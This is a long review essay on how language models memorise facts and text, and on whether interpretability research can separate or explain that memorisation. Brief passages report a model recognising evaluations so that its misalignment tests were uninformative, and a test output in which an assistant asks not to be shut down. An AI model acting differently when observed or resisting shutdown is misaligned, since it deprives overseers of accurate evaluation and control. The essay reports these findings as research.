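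It is unclear how much of a language model is lookup of this kind. The random strings that Morris and colleagues trained models to store are a pure case, as are canary strings, which are random identifiers that researchers place in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Ordinary text is more mixed. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, places factual recall between pure memory and general computation. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that memorised natural sentences become entangled with a model's general language ability. Grammar alone predicts part of any sentence, so even reciting a passage is seldom pure lookup. For most facts, the strict argument therefore applies only to the part that general patterns don't predict.

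Interpretability research has paid much more attention to generalisation than to memorisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field in terms of the mechanisms by which networks generalise. In 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability journal, that there was little mechanistic understanding of what happens when a model memorises examples.

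### Fact stores built by hand

One way to find out whether a lookup can be understood without meaningful parts is to build one. The simplest design is a linear associative memory. Each fact pairs a key $k_i$, such as the list of numbers that represents a name, with a value $v_i$, which represents the answer. The memory is a single table of weights:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{F}v_i\,k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying it by one of the keys, if all keys have length 1, gives

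$$W k_j=v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i.$$

The first term is the right answer, and the other terms are interference from the other facts. When the keys are nearly perpendicular, each product $k_i\cdot k_j$ is small, and the result is closer to the right value than to any other. For random keys and values with $d$ numbers each, this works up to roughly $F=d^2/(2\ln F)$ facts. With $d=1{,}000$, a million weights can hold about 46,000 facts.

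Every weight in this memory takes part in storing every fact, and no weight means anything on its own. We can still explain the memory completely, and the explanation predicts how many facts will fit and which ones the memory will confuse. It also shows why a model would need to scramble names. If a name's key is the sum of two perpendicular token vectors, rescaled to length 1, any two people who share a surname have keys that overlap by 0.5. Random keys in a memory of 46,000 facts typically overlap by only about 0.03.

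Real feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) are not linear, and theorists have tried to design versions that store facts as efficiently as trained ones do. Eshaan Nichani and colleagues proposed a construction in 2024. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research group published a more efficient one in November 2025, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. Their method calculates a layer's weights from a list of facts instead of training them. In this layer, an encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into the value.

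The code can be short because even fairly short random vectors are easy to tell apart. Suppose each of $F$ values has a random code of $m$ numbers, rescaled to length 1. The right code matches itself with a score of 1, while the best match among all the wrong ones scores about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{m}}.$$

With a million values and codes of 100 numbers, that comes to 0.53, so the right answer is selected by a comfortable margin. Doubling the number of values barely changes this figure. The code's length therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts, and the total number of weights grows as $F\log F$, which is the slowest growth that information theory allows.

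Trained layers show the same growth. Earlier constructions needed over 100 times as many parameters as trained layers even for evenly spread vectors, and failed on the unevenly spread vectors found in real language models. Dugan and colleagues also found that a single measure of how tightly packed the output vectors are accounted for more than 97% of the variation in how many facts a layer could store. The measure predicted capacity for both trained and hand-built layers. This is good evidence that understanding a storage scheme can be useful, even though nobody has interpreted any of the trained layers' neurons.

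It does not show that trained layers use the same scheme. Two designs can store the same number of facts in different ways, and gradient descent may never find weights like the calculated ones. In the experiments with complete transformers, Dugan and colleagues also had to remove the connections that let information bypass the fact layer and freeze parts of the attention mechanism, to prevent the transformer from storing the facts elsewhere. With these changes, a one-layer transformer recalled more than 99% of the facts in an artificial task. Spreading the output vectors further apart let a layer store more facts but made the layer harder for a transformer to use, so training would not necessarily favour the most efficient store.

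In the same kind of one-layer transformer, they replaced a trained fact layer with one that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on other tokens changed by less than 3%. It had learned to use whatever facts the layer supplied, however the facts got there.

### Treating the lookup as a sealed component

After this failure, the Google DeepMind team similarly recommends that researchers treat the early layers as a sealed component and study their output. By the end of the five layers, a simple linear formula can recover the sport from the model's internal activity, and later attention layers carry it to the answer. Interpretability researchers already accept a similar table at the start of every language model, which gives each token its own list of numbers. On the team's account, the early feed-forward layers extend that table to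 names and phrases of several tokens.

They expect most safety-relevant behaviour to depend on what later layers do with the facts. Someone checking whether a model is deceiving a user may need to know that the model has recalled a certain fact and how it uses that fact, but not how the weights encoded it. The microfeature argument doesn't count against studying those later steps, which use macrofeatures such as "plays basketball".

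The reply works best when researchers know which inputs to try. They can run 1,500 athletes through the sealed component and record its outputs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion sequences of three, and a model might have stored an unusual response to a phrase that nobody thinks to test. The team acknowledges that, without understanding the mechanism, researchers may find it hard to confirm that they have found every fact in these layers. They suggest checking how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. This check would reveal a large omission but could miss a rare phrase, which has almost no effect on average performance.

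### From complete explanation to practical goals

In December 2025, two years after *Fact Finding*, the same Google DeepMind team gave up complete explanation as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that researchers can test on current models. Nanda (2025) explains the change with two examples in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

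One example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model appeared to show no misaligned behaviour. The model had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in its internal activity between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from recognising the tests, so they became informative again. Nanda points out that this took almost no understanding of the model's mechanisms.

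The other example is the team's work on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a network's activity into separate meaningful features. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well these tools reconstructed a model's activity, but Nanda says the team learned little until it tried them on specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers had already chosen.

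Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss misbehaviour. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents in which models behaved badly.

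Nanda's talk does not mention memorisation, and Lindsey's first reasons concern monitoring and investigation, so neither change should be read as a judgement on memorisation. Of the three, only *Fact Finding* connects memorisation to the case against reverse-engineering everything in a model, counting its own lack of progress as evidence.

The connection matters particularly for an older hope, described by Nanda, of reverse-engineering a model so completely that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. If the microfeature argument is right, a complete account of a model would have to include everything the model has memorised. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold up to 3.6 gigabytes of memorised data, at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. No one could read an explanation of that length, though software could search it. Researchers don't need a complete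 account to detect a particular concept or find the cause of one incident.

### The case that neurons are readable

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged the assumption that networks are too tangled to study directly in a widely read essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks use superposition to fit unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

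On this account, many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one of them and gradually came to detect the others. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

The percentages depend on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges, because someone has to decide what counts as one job and how weak a response to include. Other researchers doubt the larger conclusion, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Estimates of 90% and 0.01% can both be reasonable,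 because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

How neurons work together is harder to explain, and many neurons are involved. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts selected for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one predicted word may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy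 to describe.

Cammarata's main claims are about what neurons respond to, not about memorisation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most direct answer to *Fact Finding*. Shone and Dunlap discuss fact recall rather than memorisation, and they list the 2023 study among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. They look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and they test their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

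They agree that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the researchers conclude that facts are "distributed" but "still readable". In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has a single clear meaning when judged by what it adds, even though the cases that activate it are unrelated. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* shows that neurons chosen in this way can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

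This weakens the claim that a distributed lookup has no readable parts, but it doesn't undermine the core of the microfeature argument. That argument concerns what the network can use before it has found the answer, and it explicitly sets aside features such as "plays basketball" that appear afterwards. "John" is part of an answer, so it belongs with the features set aside. *Fact Finding* had already reported a neuron of this kind, for baseball, and could explain what it contributed but not why it responded to one name and not another. Similarly, the neuron in Llama may respond to both a password cracker and a Gospel only because both answers happen to be "John".

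## Whether memorised content can be separated from general computation in the weights

If researchers can separate what a network has memorised from everything else it does, they may not need to explain the memorised content. They could then delete stored passages without harming other abilities, and study general computation without mistaking recall for reasoning. In a small network that learns a single rule, the two can be separated almost completely. In language models, researchers can stop most recitation by editing the weights, but memorised answers often depend on the same components as general computation.

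### Two solutions inside one small network

The clearest case comes from grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 55 plus 71 is 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

The rule that the network eventually learned works with waves. For a few frequencies $w=2\pi k/113$, the network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, then combines two numbers using identities such as

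$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w$. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, a whole number of cycles at every frequency, so every term is 1. For a wrong answer, a term may be close to 1 at one frequency, but the terms are seldom close to 1 at all of them.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the rule used, they could measure the two solutions separately. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies to measure how well the rule does alone, and excluded loss removes them to measure how well the network does without the rule. Both measures showed steady progress before the network's answers to unseen questions improved. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists the three phases that Nanda and colleagues identified: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. According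 to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sudden improvement comes during cleanup because noise from the memorised answers hampers the rule until then.

In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained the cleanup as a competition between circuits in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that their theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising. It adds that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. They therefore have to understand the algorithm first, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does. Modular addition also has no exceptions, so the stored answers become useless once the rule works, whereas a language model's stored facts remain necessary.

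### Sorting weights by loss curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for separation in a larger model. The method, developed at Goodfire, uses loss curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. It does not require knowing the algorithm.

The loss on a single memorised example typically has very sharp directions, because exact recall depends on precise weights. But different memorised examples depend on different directions. The curvature for a whole dataset of $N$ examples is an average,

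$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the curvature matrix for example $i$. Suppose that all of 1,000 examples use one direction, each with a curvature of 1, so the average is 1. Another direction matters to only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100. Its average is 0.1. The memorised direction is much sharper for its own passage but flatter on average, so sorting directions by average curvature should put shared mechanisms at the top and memorised details at the bottom.

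A full curvature matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it. For each weight matrix $W$, they run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the inputs $a$ to the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output. They average these into two smaller matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, the weights split into pieces:

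$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

The average curvature of each piece is approximately the product of the two eigenvalues. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. The researchers applied it to three late feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. Computing the split doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though they used one to choose the layers.

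The separation is only partial, because memorised text and other text both use the flat and the steep directions in the weights. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on passages that the model could recite. Some came from its training text, and others were well-known historical quotations that they had not used to develop any of the edits. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that takes examples of text to forget and learns which weights to remove, and with removing the components of a weight matrix that have the smallest singular values.

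| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest components dropped | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The drop on quotations is the more important result, because it shows that the edit works on memorised text that nobody had identified for removal. But the edit also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 20%. Dropping the weakest components worked almost as well without using any data, so the result for this model doesn't depend on curvature specifically. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for dropping the weakest components.

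The edited 7B model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. This fits the explanation, because more training text relies on common facts, which should raise their average curvature.

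The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. One problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, is to find how many sheep three cities have together. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The researchers chose this example to illustrate that the model could keep its reasoning while getting the arithmetic wrong, and other answers changed more.

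The model may have memorised sums such as 80 plus 160, or it may equally have a general method of adding that little of its training text uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Low average curvature identifies weights that matter to few examples, whether those weights store the examples or carry out a specialised computation. The modular-addition network shows that a network can learn a general method for sums, and other researchers reported in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to add. The loss of arithmetic ability is therefore good evidence that sums depend on narrowly used weights, but not that the model has memorised the sums.

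The researchers also don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which may return after further training. When they varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### Where curvature fails to separate

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the exact curvature of each layer in a small image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 directions of highest curvature gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs and less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, so no cut-off separated them.

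A second classifier was trained on photographs, 10% of which were mislabelled. When Bernstein and colleagues computed curvature from only the correctly labelled photographs, the steepest directions favoured the true labels. When they included the mislabelled ones, this separation no longer held for the network as a whole, although it did in some individual layers. The cleanest separation therefore requires knowing in advance which examples the network has memorised.

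Memorised material is harder to isolate when it resembles ordinary data. In the first layer, memorised noise images contributed mainly to the flat directions, as the theory predicts, but memorised photographs with wrong labels contributed to steep and flat directions in the same proportion as correctly labelled photographs.

Removing flat directions can sometimes restore general ability. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. With few training tasks, the transformers first learned to handle new tasks and then overfitted to the training ones. Removing flat directions from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks but worsened performance on the memorised ones. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block only made performance worse.

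### Curvature and copying in diffusion models

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use curvature to detect when copying starts. They measure how sharply the denoising loss $\ell$ bends when the image $x$ changes, instead of the weights $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x)=\lVert\nabla_x^{2}\,\ell(\phi,x)\rVert_F^{2},$$

which is the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives. They trained models on 128 or 10,240 celebrity faces and on ImageNet subsets of 128 to 4,096 images.

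For the face images, the average curvature was at first similar for training and unseen images, but the two averages separated at the step where copying began to accelerate. A developer could watch for this without generating any samples. On ImageNet, the loss on unseen images kept falling while the models copied, so a developer could not have detected the copying from the loss. The curvature of unseen ImageNet images did reach a turning point, but only when copying was already heavy, which is too late to prevent it.

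Curvature is much less informative about individual images. Around the onset of copying, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. But once a model reproduced every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared in the samples. Sule and colleagues therefore adapt counterfactual memorisation to diffusion models, using an image's log-probability as the measure of performance. Their bound on counterfactual memorisation uses the curvature of a model trained without the image, so applying the bound directly would take a separate training run for each image. Their results also don't locate memorised content in the weights, because they measure curvature with respect to the image.

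### Isolating memorised text during training

Ghosal and colleagues compared removing memorised stories from a model with removing memorised random strings. They trained small language models on 20,000 short children's stories. In one version, the training data also included 100 stories repeated 128 times, and in the other, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then looked for the neurons most responsible for the repeated material and switched them off. One method removed the random strings with little damage to the model but was less successful at removing the stories.

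Unlike a random string, a story shares its grammar and vocabulary with other stories. In a simplified model, Ghosal and colleagues prove that gradient descent stores natural text by reusing general features, even when separate ones are available. Deleting random strings successfully is therefore weak evidence that anyone could delete a novel without damaging general computation.

An initial experiment was designed to force memorised content and general computation into separate neurons. Repeated stories could change only designated neurons, and other stories could change only the remaining neurons. The resulting model predicted unseen stories worse than an ordinary one, partly because the remaining neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the designated neurons reduced performance further because the remaining neurons had come to depend on them during training.

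In their better method, called memorisation sinks, every story trains the shared neurons, which make up 70% of each feed-forward layer. The other 30% form a pool, and each story activates its own fixed selection from that pool whenever it appears. Training on other text repeatedly disturbs what the shared neurons store about a story, much as Eichin and colleagues found for repeated passages in Pythia. It disturbs the story's own selection less often, so details of the story build up in the pool, which the developer deletes after training.

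In an ordinary model, the loss on repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the pool deleted, it was about 66% of the loss in a model that had not memorised them, and the model predicted unseen stories about as well as an ordinary model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and unseen stories. Some memorised content evidently stays in the shared neurons. The method also needs labels that identify repeated texts. It still worked with errors in 10% of the labels, but much less well with errors in half. The results show that training partly determines how far memorised text can be separated, but the method can't separate it in models that already exist.

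### Memorised answers that build on correct ones

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how a network stores an answer that contradicts a rule it has learned. They trained one small transformer on four-digit addition and another on two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" About 5% of the training answers were wrong, so the models had to memorise them.

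The addition model at first gave the correct sum even for questions whose training answer was wrong. It later memorised the wrong answers but still computed the correct sum internally. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its third layer and could read the correct first digit for about half of these questions, but the memorised one for only about 10%. At the fourth and last layer, they could read the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

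For the two-step questions, the general circuit appeared to be part of the circuit that produced memorised answers. If Adam's mentor is Drew, a model has to identify Drew to work out the correct answer, but it could memorise a wrong answer without doing so. But when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity, they disrupted its memorised answers as well, though less than its correct ones.

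They also found how individual neurons store a wrong sum. The addition model had memorised 6108 as the sum of 3536 and 4028, instead of 7564. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activity on this question fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the wrong answer, but its overall pattern hardly changed. Restoring the earlier activity in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's recall of wrong answers and barely affected its answers to new sums.

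Damaging the general computation harms the memorised answers, but researchers can undo the small adjustments that store those answers and leave the general computation nearly intact. This helps to explain how an edit like Goodfire's can work even though memorised content is not self-contained. Similarly, when Merullo and colleagues edited an image classifier that had memorised randomly labelled images, the share of those images it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on unseen images also improved.

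These experiments concern wrong answers to questions whose correct answers can be computed. The results may not carry over to arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, because the model has no correct value to compute first. The transformers were also tiny, with four and eight layers.

### Circuits that start and continue a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied exact recitation in GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens, and shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorised text. They then looked for the connections between components that determine whether the model starts reciting and whether it continues.

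A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely accounted for starting a recitation of memorised text, and a circuit of 14 connections accounted for continuing it. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit had much less effect on whether a recitation began. Disrupting either circuit also greatly reduced recitation of computer code and web pages.

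The evidence that such a small circuit controls recitation is weak. The circuits accounted for the model's behaviour when the researchers replaced activity elsewhere with activity from carefully matched prompts, but not when they used zeros or averages instead. The contrasts in the test are also very narrow. In one example, the memorised text has a full stop after "is a South Korean fencer", while the model gives a higher probability to "who". A circuit that chooses between these may control sentence structure and have little to do with stored text.

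Lasy and colleagues doubt that 14 connections make up the whole mechanism. They suggest that a small trigger may start the recitation of text stored throughout the model. This would fit a 2024 study by Stoehr and colleagues, in which memorised passages were hard to alter by changing the weights that seemed most responsible for them. If there is such a trigger, safeguards could target it, but the text would still be in the weights.

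### Separate circuits in competition

Some networks develop distinct circuits for memorising and generalising. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A transformer can predict the next symbol by memorising the processes and identifying which one produced the sequence, or by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Counting also works for processes it wasn't trained on.

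The memorising circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the process, and a later layer uses this summary to retrieve the stored probabilities. The general circuit does the counting with an induction head. Both circuits begin by attending to the previous symbol, so even here they are not fully separate.

When trained on fewer than about 94 processes, the transformers memorised them without forming an induction head. When trained on more, they generalised first, and many later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimate that transformers trained on more than about 7,000 processes would never switch. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of each process, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

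The difference from *Reason to Rote* may come from the tasks. The two circuits here are alternative ways to make the same predictions, so each reduces the need for the other. In *Reason to Rote*, the addition rule still works for every question except the few with wrong sums, so training is likely to keep the rule and adjust it slightly. Language contains both situations, and nobody has measured how common each is in a large model.

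### Stored information and expressed information

A model may contain memorised information that its output does not reveal. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) separately measure how much information can be decoded from a layer's activity and how much of it the model expresses. To measure the first, they train a simple classifier to predict the next token of a known solution from that activity. To measure the second, they apply the model's own output step to the same activity. They then compare how both quantities change for problems in the training data and for similar problems outside it.

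Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems increased both quantities more for the training problems than for other problems. A reinforcement-learning method designed to expose training data mainly affected expression. It reduced how much the model expressed about solutions in general, but less so for problems the model had trained on.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues rewarded a model for correct final answers without showing it the solutions. Its accuracy on 64 training questions rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on 64 comparable questions fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. A test based on the model's loss on the solutions scored 0.494 at telling the two sets of questions apart, where 0.5 is guessing. After two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions, the same test scored 0.908. The accuracy gap is imprecise with so few questions, but it suggests that training on a question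 can change a model's behaviour without leaving the usual sign of memorisation.

An edit could stop a model from reciting memorised text without removing that text from its weights. Merullo and colleagues edited late layers and judged the result mainly by the text the model produced, so the memorised passages may still be decodable from its earlier layers.

### Reading a circuit as evidence of reasoning

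Interpretability researchers often present a circuit as evidence of how a model arrives at an answer. If memorised content and general computation were fully separate in the weights, researchers could remove the memorised content and see whether the circuit still produced the answer. If it did, the circuit would probably work on new questions too. The curvature edit isn't reliable enough for this test because it also removes arithmetic, which the model may compute rather than recall.

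If memorised answers build on general computation, a sensible intermediate step is much weaker evidence that the model reasoned step by step. In the two-step model, a researcher would find the mentor's identity in the internal activity, and removing it would make the answer less likely. Both results would suggest step-by-step reasoning, even if the answer was wrong and memorised. A better test would replace the mentor with someone else. If the model had worked out the answer, it should change to fit the new mentor, but there is no reason to expect this of a memorised answer.

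The difficulty remains even when the circuits are separate, because a memorising circuit can also pass this test. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the summary in the memorising circuit with one from a different process, the transformer's predictions changed to match that process. The circuit had a meaningful intermediate step that controlled the output, but tests on sequences from new processes showed that it worked only for processes in the training set. With a language model trained on trillions of tokens, it is much harder to be sure that a question is new, because the data could contain a paraphrase of it.

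## Whether a model's outputs can be explained by its training data

Another way to find out whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is to look at the training data it learned from. The Google DeepMind team suggested this in *Fact Finding*, after failing to explain how a model looks up an athlete's sport. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept that it can be useful to know why a finished model gave a particular answer, but they think a science of AI should also explain why training produced the behaviour. Such an explanation would apply to every model trained the same way, whereas a circuit found in one network may not exist in another.

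Training-data attribution aims to identify the examples responsible for an output, but "responsible" is ambiguous. It can mean that the output would change if developers reshuffled the data and retrained without the example, or that the example led this particular finished model to produce the output. An example can be responsible in one sense but not the other, because examples that come late in training have more influence. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers often confuse the two meanings.

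### How influence functions work

Retraining a large model without each example in turn is far too expensive. Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss on $N$ examples. If one example $z$ then counts for slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, the best weights move at the rate

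$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, with its minus sign, is the direction in which $z$ pulls the weights. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move furthest in flat directions, where the other examples resist least. The influence of $z$ on some quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, is then

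$$I_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*),$$

and adding one more copy of $z$ to the training set changes $f$ by about $I_f(z)/N$.

If a model's only weight is the number it always predicts, and its loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average of the data and the curvature is 1. A value 10 above the average has an influence of 10, so adding a second copy to a dataset of 1,000 values should raise the prediction by 10/1,000, or 0.01. The exact increase is 10/1,001, or about 0.00999.

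For a model with 52 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, so Grosse and colleagues use the EK-FAC approximation. It ignores interactions between layers and, like Goodfire's curvature edit, builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices. It then measures the curvature separately along each of the resulting directions, which makes it more accurate. In tests, EK-FAC matched an older method that was orders of magnitude slower.

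The formula assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights, which never happens with large models. Several studies have found that influence functions poorly predict the effects of retraining. The functions more accurately predict the result of a more limited experiment, in which researchers adjust the finished model to fit the example better while penalising any change to its weights or its other outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this experiment rather than retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations such as the formation of a circuit. Their estimates also leave out attention layers and fine-tuning.

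### Quotations, facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. When the output was a famous quotation, the 100 most influential training passages all contained nearly the same words. For ordinary outputs, no single passage dominated. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

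A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a training passage would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. For part of the Gettysburg Address, the top passage scored 0.452, so another copy would make the model's continuation about 57% more likely. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top passage scored only 0.009, so another copy would raise the probability by less than 1%. A model can therefore recite a sentence even though no single copy of it matters much. This could be because many documents quote the line, or because the model is already almost certain of the words.

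In larger models, the most influential training passages resembled the output in more abstract ways. In one test output, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages merely shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Yet influence depended on word order even in the largest models. A passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the answer before the subject of the question.

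Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. For each of two Cohere models, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. The table gives the share of questions whose answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

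| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues found that the sample contained the answer to a step for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with these answers ranked below the 500 most influential. The top documents more often showed how to do the calculation. Documents with the formula for the slope of a line, or a program for it, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while most factual questions depended on different documents.

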